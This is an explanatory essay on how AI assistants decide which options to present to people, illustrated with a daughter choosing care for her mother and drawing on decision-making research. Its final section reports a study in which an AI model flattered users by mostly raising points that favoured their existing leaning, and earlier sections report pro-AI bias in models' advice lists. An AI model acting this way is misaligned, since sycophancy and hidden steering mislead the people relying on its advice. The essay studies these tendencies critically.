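# How AI assistants choose which options people consider

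## What does an AI assistant decide when it lists someone's options?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best known. People use assistants to draft letters, look things up and get advice on questions such as whether to leave a job, which treatment to raise with a doctor, or what to do about an ageing parent. The reply often includes a short list of things the person could do. The assistant chooses what goes on that list, and it could have chosen other options.

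ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which matches the company's own count in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Only some of those users want advice, but even a small share of them would mean that a lot of people read such lists.

Take a woman whose mother is in her eighties, lives alone and has started to fall. She asks an assistant, "Should I move my mother into a care home?" Her question names one course of action and asks for a yes or a no. Here are ten things she could do:

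- move her mother into a care home
- book a few weeks in a care home as a trial
- move her mother into sheltered housing (a flat of her own in a building with a warden)
- hire a live-in carer
- hire carers who visit a few times a day
- find her mother a place at a day centre
- take her mother into her own home
- share the visits with her brother
- fit her mother's house with rails, a stairlift and a fall alarm
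- change nothing for three months, then look again

Now suppose the assistant answers with four suggestions. (No model wrote this answer, but it is a plausible one.)

1. A care home. Staff are there day and night, which matters after a fall. Visit two or three, read the inspection reports, and go at a mealtime.
2. Sheltered housing. She would have her own flat, with a warden on site.
3. A live-in carer. She could stay where she is, but this is expensive.
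4. Moving in with you. This can put a lot of strain on a family.

The answer is sensible, but the assistant could have given many others from the same ten possibilities. There are 210 ways to pick four items from ten, or 5,040 if their order counts, and the assistant could also vary how much it says about each. Here, "decide" means only that the answer could have been different and that the daughter may act on the one she got.

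### Options, menus and what people weigh

Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, found that researchers use the word "option" in at least four ways. One study of police officers in a simulated threat counted the statement "I think the suspect has a gun" as an option. Sports scientists counted different speeds and angles for throwing a basketball. Kalis and her co-authors proposed that options are "representations of candidates for goal-directed action". By this definition, an option is a thought about something the person might actually decide to do, so daydreams don't count.

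On this definition, a person can have an option that is impossible. Someone who plans to see the *Night Watch* at the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, has still generated an option. Sharing the visits with her brother may be possible for the daughter, but it isn't an option for her because she hasn't thought of it. A suggestion in the assistant's answer becomes an option in this strict sense when she takes it up as something she might do. In everyday speech, people already call the suggestions on the list options, which usually does no harm.

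Kalis and her co-authors say that their definition comes from conceptual analysis, not experiments, and many researchers use a different one. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference paper that supports the mental view, says the decision sciences usually assume the opposite, that options are whatever alternatives exist in the world. On that assumption, a man choosing where to take his partner for dinner has every restaurant in town among his options, including the ones he has never heard of.

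The *feasible set* is everything a person could do, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The *menu* is the options an assistant presents to her as available. The *consideration set* is the options she weighs before choosing.

Economists and marketing researchers have long studied how people narrow a menu of options to a consideration set, the options they actually consider. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) describes people who choose from only part of the menu because attention takes effort. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) gives the example of someone booking a hotel online who asks for a rating of at least 7, three stars and a price between $150 and $200 a night, which reduces five hundred hotels to three. She set those filters herself and can loosen them. By the time the daughter reads her four suggestions, the assistant has already done most of the narrowing without her input.

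Each set is usually smaller than the one before. The daughter can do at least ten things, the menu has four, and she may consider only two, because she has no spare bedroom and can't afford a live-in carer. But a set can also include options missing from the one before. Sheltered housing might have a two-year waiting list, so the menu would include something she can't do now. She may also have thought of her brother before she typed the question, and would then be considering an option that isn't on the menu. Models like the one in *Filtering Down to Size* exclude that last case, since in them people consider only what is on the menu.

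A short menu can limit a person to options that share a feature, as well as reducing their number. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) includes a version of an older idea, elimination by aspects, in which one feature of the alternatives catches a person's attention and she ignores everything that lacks it. Let *S* be the set of alternatives and *B_j* the set of things that have feature *j*. Feature *j* catches her attention with probability *ω_j*, and her consideration set is then the overlap *B_j ∩ S*. The probability that she considers a particular set *T* is the sum of *ω_j* over all the features for which *B_j ∩ S = T*.

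The daughter's case can be worked through with just two features. Five of her ten possibilities have the feature "someone is within call at night": the care home, the trial stay, sheltered housing, the live-in carer and moving in with her. Six have the feature "my mother stays in her own house": the live-in carer again, visiting carers, the day centre, sharing the visits, adapting the house, and waiting. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance, a made-up figure, that staying in the house is the feature that strikes her. If it does, she has six possibilities to weigh when choosing from all ten. When choosing from the assistant's four, she has only the live-in carer, which the assistant has just told her is expensive. A real person might add ideas of her own. Still, cutting the list from ten to four removes five of the six possibilities that suit a daughter who wants her mother to stay at home,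 but only one of the five that suit a daughter who worries about nights.

### Include, omit, order, describe

When an AI assistant lists someone's options, it decides which to include, which to omit, what order to put them in, and how much detail to give each. Any of these decisions may express a value.

The assistant first decides what goes on the list. All four suggestions put somebody within call at night, so the list favours safety over independence. Rails and a fall alarm, which are not on it, would leave the mother at more risk but with more control over her day, and some people in their eighties would accept that trade. Even an option the daughter would never pick can change how the others look to her (psychologists call such an option a decoy).

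There is some evidence that models consistently favour certain options in the lists they give. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at open-ended advice on investments, courses of study, careers and startups, and used a fixed dictionary of terms to count suggestions related to AI. At least one appeared in 75.18 per cent of the top-five lists. The share was close to 100 per cent for study and startups, 61.45 per cent for careers and 41.45 per cent for investments. When AI did appear, its average best position was 1.23, so it usually came first. A reader who saw only her own list couldn't have spotted this pattern. The counts don't show that the advice was bad, since AI may well be a good thing to study.

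Leaving an option out is a separate decision from including one. If the assistant were given exactly ten possibilities and asked for four, choosing the four would also settle which six to omit. But nobody gives it such a list, and the daughter can't argue with a suggestion she never sees. The invented answer leaves out her brother, perhaps only because she never mentioned him. Either way, the list implies that caring for her mother is the daughter's job. It also leaves out waiting, which makes acting now look better.

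*Options as mentalia* distinguishes two ways a possibility can fail to become an option. A person may lack the information to imagine it, or she may imagine it and judge that it isn't feasible for her, like someone who can picture becoming a doctor but doesn't believe that people like her do. If the daughter has never heard of sheltered housing, the assistant only has to mention it. If she ruled out her brother years ago, a list that omits him leaves that judgment unchallenged, but naming him might not help much without some reason to think he would say yes.

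The order of the options can favor the mother's wishes or the daughter's time. Suppose the mother has said that she wants to live with family. Listing that option last, after three arrangements in which someone else provides the care, ranks the daughter's time above her mother's wishes. Listing it first would do the opposite. Even if the assistant listed the options alphabetically, one of them would still come first.

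The last decision, what detail to give about each option, is easy to overlook. The assistant advises on next steps for the care home but attaches a warning to moving in with the daughter. It mentions the cost of a live-in carer but not of a care home, which is rarely cheap. Cost therefore counts only against the mother staying at home.

How much detail people get can depend on things they have forgotten telling the assistant. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this on 20 scenarios in which the right choice depends on the user's values. An answer counted as "directive" only if two judges agreed that it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. When the assistant's stored memory of the user was neutral, 0 to 3 per cent of answers were directive, depending on the model. The range was 3 to 38 per cent with a stored preference for short answers, and 15 to 55 per cent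 with an explicit request to keep things simple. The exact rates deserve caution because the set of scenarios is small and the result is reported outside the paper's main text. A user who has just asked for simplicity knows why the answer is short, but she doesn't see a stored preference being applied.

A list can favour safety or protect the daughter's time even if nobody meant it to. The assistant could not solve this by listing everything. Kalis and her co-authors point out that generating options never means listing all the things one could do, such as standing on one's head, or buying seven cans of tomatoes, or eight. Generating an option already involves some evaluation. Any list short enough to read has to favour something, so the question is what it should favour and by what standard.

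### Why a menu from an assistant is unlike a shelf

Shops have always chosen what to stock and what to put at eye level. But a shelf is the same for every customer, so customers can compare what they saw, and a journalist can photograph it. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asked what would happen if someone rearranged a cafeteria's food for each person. He noted that websites already work this way, choosing which options each person sees and how to frame them.

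The websites Susser had in mind include online shops that show each visitor different goods, but those goods come from an existing stock. An assistant writes its suggestions in response to the daughter's question and how she words it, and there may be no catalogue to check them against.

A page of search results would also let the daughter see who was speaking in each source. It would give her a care-home company's site, a charity's guide and perhaps a forum post by someone who regretted the decision. The assistant gives her one answer in one voice, even when it adds links. Some search traffic is moving to assistants. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, and says that people now ask it about health and finance. OpenAI hasn't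 explained how it made the comparison, and an older outside estimate, from mid-2025 data, was about 12 per cent.

Nothing in the four suggestions shows that the brother could have been among them, whereas a shopper can see an empty space on a shelf and someone searching online can see that there is a second page of results. The daughter can ask "What else?" and will probably get more ideas, but first she has to suspect that something is missing.

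### Help, or influence nobody sees

People disagree about how worrying this is. One camp sees list-making mainly as help that people clearly need. Kalis and her co-authors write that you can never act on an option if you don't see that it is one, and experiments in which people list their options unaided suggest that they miss many. A woman who has never heard of sheltered housing can't choose it, so an assistant that mentions it, free of charge and late at night, helps her. Social workers and friends routinely select which options to mention too, and people are mostly grateful.

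The other camp worries about influence that the person can't see. Susser argues that people stop noticing tools once they are used to them, and so don't weigh the tools' influence when they decide. In one of his examples, the Garmin Connect fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual and offered a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Susser was writing about apps and websites before chat assistants were common, and disguising an advertisement is much more clearly wrong than forgetting to mention a brother. It is harder to say whether an honest but lopsided list of options could ever count as manipulation.

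The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Susser grants that it isn't bad in itself for algorithms to set people's options; he objects that the process is hidden. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing the assistant's list with different things. Its four decent suggestions look like a gain compared with what the daughter would have come up with alone, but a loss compared with the list she might have had, with her brother on it. She'll never find out about that loss, and if the assistant tends to leave out brothers, it does so for a great many families at once. A lot then depends on whether she would have thought of him without prompting.

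## How many options do people think of on their own, and how good are they?

Psychologists call it option generation when people think of courses of action that nobody has suggested to them. The best-known problem they have used to study it is a shortage of parking spaces. In the early 1980s, Charles Gettys's laboratory at the University of Oklahoma asked students to imagine that they were student representatives on the university's parking committee. The students wrote down every idea for easing the shortage that came to mind, good or bad, and had no time limit.

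*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) explains how the team scored the answers. They pooled everyone's ideas and sorted them into a tree, with broad strategies as the limbs and particular ways of carrying them out as the branches. Other people then judged which ideas were feasible and rated how much each was worth. The tree was incomplete, since more students would have added more ideas. Comparing one student's ideas with it is therefore a fairly lenient test.

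The typical student wrote down 11.2 ideas. Only 4.4 of them had a positive value, and about 2.5 scored above 45 points, on a scale where the best idea scored 100. The tree held 25 ideas above that line, so the typical student found about a tenth of the good ones. The 45-point line is arbitrary, but Gettys reports that other cut-offs lead to similar conclusions. These were the ten best ideas:

| Idea | Value | Students who thought of it |
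|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and local transit services | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Mark out more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at an outlying site and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and shuttle students in | 57.5 | 3% |
| Make parking stickers cheaper for carpools | 55 | 10% |
| Advertise the advantages of bicycles and motorcycles | 55 | 7% |
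| Offer more afternoon and evening courses | 51 | 10% |
| Let students use some service-vehicle spaces | 50 | 3% |
| Use spare ground around the fraternities | 50 | 10% |

Adding up the last column shows that the average student thought of 1.2 of these ten ideas, usually the high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time. The ten ideas are worth 616 points together. The average student's ideas were worth about 84 of those points, or 14 per cent, calculated by weighting each idea's points by the share of students who had it.

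That figure probably exaggerates the practical loss. No committee would carry out all ten ideas, and Gettys warns that the values of separate ideas don't strictly add up. Someone who needs only one good plan loses less. A student who thought of the high-rise car park but not the trolley still had an idea worth 77.5, compared with 100 for the trolley. But roughly a third of the students thought of neither, and the best remaining idea was worth 60.

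Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why the students thought of so few good ideas. In a follow-up, researchers paid one group up to a dollar for each good idea and another group 50 cents for each idea of any kind, while a third group got no bonus. All three groups still came up with only two or three good ideas each. The researchers also asked people how many good ideas they had missed, and the typical guess was about three (in another study, four or five). Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, which the patient doesn't notice. The journal version is *An evaluation of human act generation performance*, by Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987).

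### What comes to mind first

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments with 3,972 people. They argue that the mind uses two estimates of how good an option is. One is a stored average of how well the option has worked out in the past ("steak is good"). The other takes the present case into account ("tonight's guest is a vegetarian"). The stored value is quick to look up, and on their account it largely determines which options come to mind. People then work out the value for the present case only for those few options.

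Each action *A_i* has a stored value *V̂(A_i)* and a value *V(A_i, C)* in the present context *C*. In the paper's simulations, a person recalls the *K* actions with the highest *V̂* and then picks the one with the highest *V*. She therefore misses the best option in context whenever at least *K* other actions have a higher stored value.

Considering only a few options is usually a sensible way to save effort. Morris and colleagues simulated a person with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in context took one unit, and carrying one out took 25. Evaluating every action left her time to carry out only the best one, while acting purely by habit let her act 41 times with mediocre results. Whenever an action's stored value was an imperfect guide to its present value, she did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions.

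In one of the experiments, the researchers asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited that evening. The two ratings were almost unrelated, so the researchers could tell their effects apart.

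Among the 185 people analysed, 66 per cent of the foods that came to mind were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking, and 13 per cent were below it. For suitability that evening, 49 per cent were above the midpoint and 33 per cent below, so about a third were a poor fit for the problem people had been set. Their final choices were much better, with 85 per cent above the midpoint for suitability and only about 3 per cent below.

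A patient's favourite foods might be steak, curry and pizza, and she might find scrambled eggs boring. Eggs, cooked dry, may still be the best thing she could make after the surgery. But if her favourites come to mind first and she considers nothing else, she'll choose the least bad of the three, however carefully she compares them.

The dinner experiment relied on people remembering what they had thought of, and the researchers couldn't know which foods each person had failed to consider. A second set of experiments dealt with the latter problem by using the twelve months as the options. People first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (May is the best answer), and the researchers stressed that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often,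 though the effect was modest. On the fitted trend, the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 40 per cent higher than for a 1-point month, and about 25 per cent higher in a preregistered repeat. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

People also find it hard to stop thinking of options they like. When Morris and colleagues asked people which dinner they would least want, liked foods came to mind over six times as often as disliked foods did when the question was which dinner they would most want. They also cite research, including *How we know what not to think* (2019) by Phillips, Morris and Cushman, which suggests that value affects what comes to mind when people explain causes or make moral judgements, as well as when they make decisions.

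If years of unanswered calls have taught the daughter that asking her brother is pointless, for example, she may not think of him now, even if he has just retired and moved back to town.

### Options with no past

Stored value can't be the whole explanation, because some good options have never been tried. Only about 10 per cent of the Oklahoma students suggested painting the parking lines closer together because cars had become smaller. Gettys points out that all the students must have done something similar when squeezing another book onto a full shelf, so the other students had the knowledge but didn't connect it with parking.

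Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, tested whether a good memory is enough to make such connections. They gave 141 Italian students six minutes each on three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity, and saving energy at home. The students also took tests of memory, mental control and reasoning. To measure ideation, the ability to produce varied ideas on demand, they listed unusual uses for things like a brick or a tyre. Some students came up with six or seven times as many options as others.

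The basic tests of memory, control and reasoning explained only 2 to 5 per cent of the differences between students in how many options they produced. Ideation explained a further 14 to 19 per cent, after allowing for verbal fluency and knowledge of the topic. The verbal fluency tests also ask for long lists, of animals or of words beginning with S, but they predicted much less. So the link with ideation probably isn't just due to the similarity between listing uses for a brick and listing ways to save energy. Knowledge and experience helped with home energy, the most familiar problem, so memory may matter more when people have dealt with something before, and ideation more when they haven't.

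Two people may list the same number of options but differ greatly in how varied those options are. *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* reports three experiments in which people wrote down options for everyday problems one after another. The researchers used language models to compare the options' meaning and tone. The first options tended to be good and similar to each other, while later ones were more varied but less good. Judging options by their wording has limits, since a pleasant-sounding option can be bad, but the pattern fits the Oklahoma results. When students there returned to the parking problem after a week, they mostly produced variations on what they had already written, averaging only 0.9 new broad strategies each.

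### Objectives people forget

People also fail to think of some of their own objectives when making a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students what mattered to them in choosing a business school, which they had recently done. Each student first wrote a list unaided, then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 and marked which of these matched something they had already written. On average, the 62 students who properly completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives, of which 6.0 matched their own lists. They had not thought of the other 7.6 on their own.

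Some of the 7.6 objectives may not have mattered much to the students, since ticking a box is easy. But the students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and on average they had missed 4.0 of the ten. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had missed the most important one. Seeing an objective in print may have made it seem more important than it was, and most of the top five did come from the students' own lists. Bond and colleagues found the same general pattern in two more studies, including one of students who were still choosing a summer internship, and among 12 executives at a technology company.

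People look for options that serve the aims they have in mind, so forgetting an objective can make them miss a whole group of options. Most of the Oklahoma students seem to have read "solve the parking problem" as "build more parking". They almost always thought of adding spaces, but only 37 per cent thought of any way to use the existing spaces better. Similarly, if the daughter is thinking only about what happens if her mother falls at night, she'll probably look into care homes and live-in carers. If it occurred to her that her mother is also lonely, she would have a reason to consider the day centre and visits from her brother. Otherwise, even if someone suggests the day centre, she'll judge it by whether it prevents falls at night, which it doesn't.

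Gettys's laboratory ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. After students said they had run out of ideas, it gave one group general strategies, such as getting more parking without building any, and another group specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. The general hints led to 3.4 new ideas per person and the specific ones to 1.3. Students could turn a strategy into examples but had trouble inferring the strategy from an example. A strategy isn't quite the same as an objective, but the result is some reason for an assistant to ask what a person is trying to achieve before it lists options.

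### When the first idea is good enough

There is a more cheerful line of research, in which people's first ideas are often their best. Its best-known slogan is "take the first", a rule of thumb for familiar tasks that tells you to choose one of the first options that come to mind. The name comes from Johnson and Raab's *Take the first* (2003), a study of handball players choosing what to do under heavy time pressure. As Del Missier and colleagues describe the results, the players' later options tended to be worse than their earlier ones, and considering more options led to poorer and less consistent choices. (They add that another team found the opposite.)

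Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experienced people working under pressure, similarly argues that experts recognise what kind of situation they are in, and that the first workable action they think of is usually good enough. In a study of chess players, he and his colleagues found that the moves players thought of early tended to be better than those they thought of later. But Del Missier and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that even experienced players miss many good moves.

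Both readings can be right because the studies measured different things. Gettys counted the options missing from people's lists, while Johnson and Raab looked at the quality of the options people thought of first. A person's first idea can be excellent even if most of the other good ideas never occur to her. Whether the missing options matter depends on how good the first ones are and how much is lost by settling for something decent. Del Missier and colleagues' own results were mixed on the separate question of whether people decide better when they do consider several options.

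Familiarity seems to be the main condition separating the two sets of findings. Del Missier and colleagues suggest that stopping early works when time is short and a reasonably good choice will do, but is riskier when the problem is complex or unfamiliar and the choice matters a lot. Quick feedback probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it directly. If Morris and colleagues are right that options come to mind because of how well they have worked before, people need to have tried options and seen the results for the good ones to come to mind. A handball player has thrown thousands of passes and found out within seconds whether each one worked. In the simulations, choosing by habit alone was the best policy when the stored value of options perfectly matched their current value.

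Expertise doesn't guarantee a full list, however. Gettys reports that experienced car mechanics, asked what might be wrong with a car, left out many possible causes and were too confident in the ones they had named. They were looking for explanations rather than actions, but they seem to show the same weakness. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, tested psychology graduate students on a problem in their own field, and the students did far better than the undergraduates in earlier studies. But the graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem outside their field and scored about twice as high on a test of ideation, so expertise may not have been the reason.

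The daughter's decision has little in common with a handball player's. She may decide about a care home only once, it could take months to see how the move has gone, and she won't find out what would have happened if her brother had taken the weekends.

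## Do people decide better when they compare several options?

Someone who asks "Should I move my mother into a care home?" is framing the choice as a whether-or-not decision, in which they accept or reject one proposal without comparing it with alternatives. Most of the evidence on such decisions comes from studies of managers. Paul Nutt, a professor of management science at Ohio State University, spent more than twenty years collecting real decisions on matters such as new products, staffing and equipment, and tracking their outcomes.

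In one of Nutt's cases, a company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump if the manufacturer developed a missing part. The manufacturer worked on the part for eight years and never found a suitable material. The chief executive gave up only when energy prices fell. Nutt points out that managers in this position keep asking how to make the heat pump work, instead of broader questions such as how to increase sales or what product would go well with their air conditioners.

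Teenagers do much the same. *Decisive* (Chip and Dan Heath, 2013), a popular book that draws on Nutt's work, cites a study by Baruch Fischhoff in which 65 per cent of teenagers' decisions involved one explicit alternative or none. Even when choosing clothes, they had no second option in mind 40 per cent of the time.

### What Nutt counted as failure

Business writers often repeat a set of figures from Nutt. In the version in *How more options can help make better decisions faster*, 71 per cent of leadership teams consider only one option, and their decisions fail 52 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when they consider several. *The problem of decision choice* (2019), quoting Steven Johnson's book *Farsighted*, instead gives the share that weighed more than one alternative (29 per cent) and adds that only 15 per cent involved an active search for new options.

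The Heath Brothers trace the comparison of failure rates to a table in a 1993 paper by Nutt, which covered 168 decisions. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) reports on a larger set of 356 decisions, in which managers developed several options in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. They succeeded in 70 per cent of cases when they did and 56 per cent when they did not. The failure rates were therefore 30 and 44 per cent, a gap of 14 points rather than 20, though single-option decisions were even more common than the popular figure suggests.

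The estimate of the gap is also imprecise. Even if as many as 71 of the 356 decisions had several options, a standard 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 26 percentage points. It's unclear which measure of success these figures use. If fewer than a fifth of the decisions had several options, the overall success rate should be between 56 and 59 per cent, but Nutt's main table gives 62 per cent on one measure and 50 on the other. The table leaves out decisions that used more than one tactic, which may explain the mismatch.

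Nutt measured whether organisations used what they had decided on. After two years, 62 per cent of decisions were still at least partly in use, and 50 per cent were in full use. He based his claim that half of all decisions fail on the second figure. An Ohio State University report on his research gives a failure rate of 37 per cent, counting only decisions that managers never put to use.

By Nutt's test, a merger succeeds if the companies complete it, even if they later regret it. He does say that the people involved also tended to rate decisions that stayed in use as more valuable. So his figures are some evidence of whether decisions were good, but they mostly measure whether decisions stayed in use.

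### Six times as many very good decisions

The other popular figure comes from Gemunden and Hauschildt (1985), in *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions*. They studied a medium-sized German technology firm whose leaders graded their own past decisions. *How to make better decisions* reports that the percentage of "hits" was six times higher when the team had considered two alternatives instead of one. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) shortened this to people doing "six times better", which is a different claim.

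The leaders graded 26 per cent of their decisions very good, 40 per cent satisfactory and 34 per cent poor, according to the Heath Brothers. If, for example, half the decisions had involved only one option, a sixfold ratio would mean that about 7 per cent of those decisions were very good, compared with about 45 per cent of the others. That is a big difference, but the ratio looks dramatic partly because the smaller number is close to zero. The ratio also doesn't show how many decisions were merely satisfactory.

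The leaders graded their decisions thoroughly, in four sessions of four hours each, and seem to have been hard on themselves. But they were still judging their own decisions, in a single firm. A manager who remembers weighing two plans may rate the decision more highly for that reason alone. *Ex-Post Rationalisation in Business Decision Making* (2017) cites findings that decision makers' satisfaction is unrelated to their objective performance, although its own field study and laboratory experiment gave mixed results.

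### Is it the extra option that helps?

Researchers didn't assign these managers to consider several options, so something else may explain their better decisions. Careful managers may search more and also do everything else better, and managers with plenty of time can both look for alternatives and fix problems. Easy decisions could also be the ones where alternatives are easy to find. Gemunden and Hauschildt checked that last possibility and found that decisions with several options turned out better whether they were simple or complex. This doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

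Nutt's data suggest another explanation, which is that searching for options gets people involved. When managers gave the people affected a part in the decision, through a task force for example, 80 per cent of decisions lasted two years. When managers announced what would happen, 53 per cent did. Asking staff for ideas gives a manager more options, but it also makes the staff want the result to work. Since Nutt counts a decision as successful if people keep using it, that goodwill could raise the success rate even if the chosen option were no better than the first one proposed.

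In his paper, some managers asked vendors for proposals, learned from the replies and then searched again. All nine of their decisions succeeded, compared with 51 per cent in full use after a single search. But nine is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true success rate of about two thirds.

An experiment can separate the effect of having more options from the effect of being the kind of person who looks for them. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (2010), Dow and colleagues had some people design web advertisements several at a time and others design them one after another. The people who worked on several at once got better results. Both groups made more than one version, so the benefit seems to come from having alternatives side by side before settling on a direction. But an advertisement is easy to redo and its designer soon gets feedback, neither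 of which is true of moving a parent.

Experiments on ordinary decisions give less support to the idea that comparing several options helps. The Italian students who produced more options for problems like parking didn't consistently decide better. In organisations, comparing several options is fairly reliably associated with better decisions, and experiments in design give some support, but we have no good estimate of how much a second option improves a personal decision.

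### What a second option can add

Simple arithmetic shows why another option might help even if the person choosing is no more careful than before. Suppose the options' qualities are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that all *n* options fall below *x* is *xⁿ*, so the expected quality of the best one is the integral of 1 − *xⁿ* from 0 to 1, which is *n*/(*n* + 1).

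That comes to 0.50 with one option, 0.67 with two, 0.75 with three and 0.80 with four. The second option adds 0.17 and the fourth only 0.05. People may gain even less from later options, because they don't look at all of them equally. The University of Basel's *For complex decisions, narrow them down to two* (2020) describes two experiments in which researchers tracked the eye movements of 139 people. When choosing between several alternatives, people mostly looked at the two most promising.

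The calculation assumes that the options differ and that the person can tell which is best. To relax both assumptions, let *r* be the chance that the second option is effectively a copy of the first, and *p* the chance that she picks the better one when they do differ. The better of two independent options has an expected quality of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so her expected result is

0.5 + (1 − *r*)(*p* − 0.5)/3.

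| Chance of picking the better option | Options always differ | Second is a copy half the time | Second is a copy nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who picks the better option three times in four, and who half the time gets a second option that copies the first, gains 0.04 instead of 0.17. She gains nothing if she can only guess, and if something misleads her into picking the worse option more often than not, she would have been better off with only one option. Similar options are a particular worry with AI systems because the ideas they generate often resemble each other.

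A second option also helps less when the first is already good. If a person has one option of known quality *q*, a second random option adds (1 − *q*)²/2 on average, which is 0.125 when *q* is 0.5 but only 0.02 when *q* is 0.8. This is why the handball players lose little by acting on their first idea.

Rejecting a proposal leaves things as they are, so a whether-or-not decision already has a second option, though people may not examine it. If the daughter has properly thought through leaving her mother where she is, an assistant's first new suggestion is her third option, and on the simple model it adds 0.08.

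In *How Often Do Companies Make Right Decisions*, Biney, DesArmier and colleagues try to explain Nutt's results, starting from the claim that companies succeed about half the time with one alternative and two thirds of the time with two. They assume that each company has one main competitor and succeeds if its project is the better one. If both companies consider one project, each wins half the time. If one company considers two projects and its rival considers one, the first company has two of the three projects, so it has the best one with probability 2/3.

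The model explains a kind of success that Nutt didn't measure. He asked whether organisations used their decisions, not whether they beat a competitor, and only 126 of the decisions in his table came from for-profit companies. Many of the rest came from hospitals and public agencies deciding things like how to schedule an operating room. In the model, the advantage of considering two projects also disappears once the rival considers two as well. The daughter has no rival, so a better option is worth just as much to her however many options other families consider.

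### Too many options, or too few

The usual argument against offering more options is choice overload, the idea that people with too many options choose badly, feel worse about their choice or don't choose at all. The best-known example comes from Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 24 jams or 6. About 30 per cent of the shoppers who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large one.

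Later research found that the effect is far from universal. The Heath Brothers describe a 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, which pooled results from more than 5,000 people. Adding options didn't reliably reduce satisfaction or the motivation to choose, and people who knew what they liked tended to be happier with more options. *Choice overload* (2015), a meta-analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, concluded that overload occurs when, for example, options are hard to compare or people are unsure what they want. Both conditions could easily apply to someone choosing care for a parent.

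The typical experiment compares about five options with about thirty. Some researchers have found people putting off a choice between just two options, but there is little reason to think that going from one option to three usually causes trouble.

In everyday life, people more often report having too few options than too many. Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes a survey of about 7,400 people in China, Japan, India, Russia, Brazil and the United States. Respondents said how many options they had and how many they would ideally like when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. They had fewer than they wanted 51 per cent of the time and more 14 per cent of the time. Having too few options usually went with a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many.

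Saying in a survey that you want more options takes little effort, whereas comparing them takes work, so the 51 per cent may overstate how many people would really use them. Being satisfied with a choice also doesn't mean it was a good one. But the researchers point out, consistent with the arithmetic above, that a long list can still leave people short of choice if the differences between the options are trivial. Five care homes run by the same company would be an example.

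### When the adviser is an assistant

An assistant could help someone make a decision by adding options, or by pointing out what she has overlooked about the ones she already has. It could also just agree with her, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy, which would make its second opinion of little use.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how chatting with an AI model affects people's choices. About 1,500 American adults each did ten tasks from a set of thirty, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In each task, people first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided straight away, and in others they first chatted with an AI model for a few minutes. The model either responded in its ordinary style or had an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

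The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 per cent predicted that chatting with such a model would push people further towards what they already favoured.

Without a chat, the final choices of people leaning in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with the ordinary version narrowed the gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people tend to overlook considerations against their own leaning, so the 38 per cent on the other side may have carried more weight. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. This is a better sign of improvement than the narrower gap, because two people with different values may have good reason to choose differently.

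With the extra instruction, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the narrowing nearly vanished. People became more certain of their answers than after an ordinary chat, even though their accuracy seems to have improved less. But they rated this version slightly less useful and enjoyable.

This is good evidence that an ordinary assistant can help people weigh a choice even though it favors the views they already hold. But every task came with a fixed set or range of answers, so the model couldn't help by suggesting an unlisted option. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity or self-image, as a decision about a parent often does.

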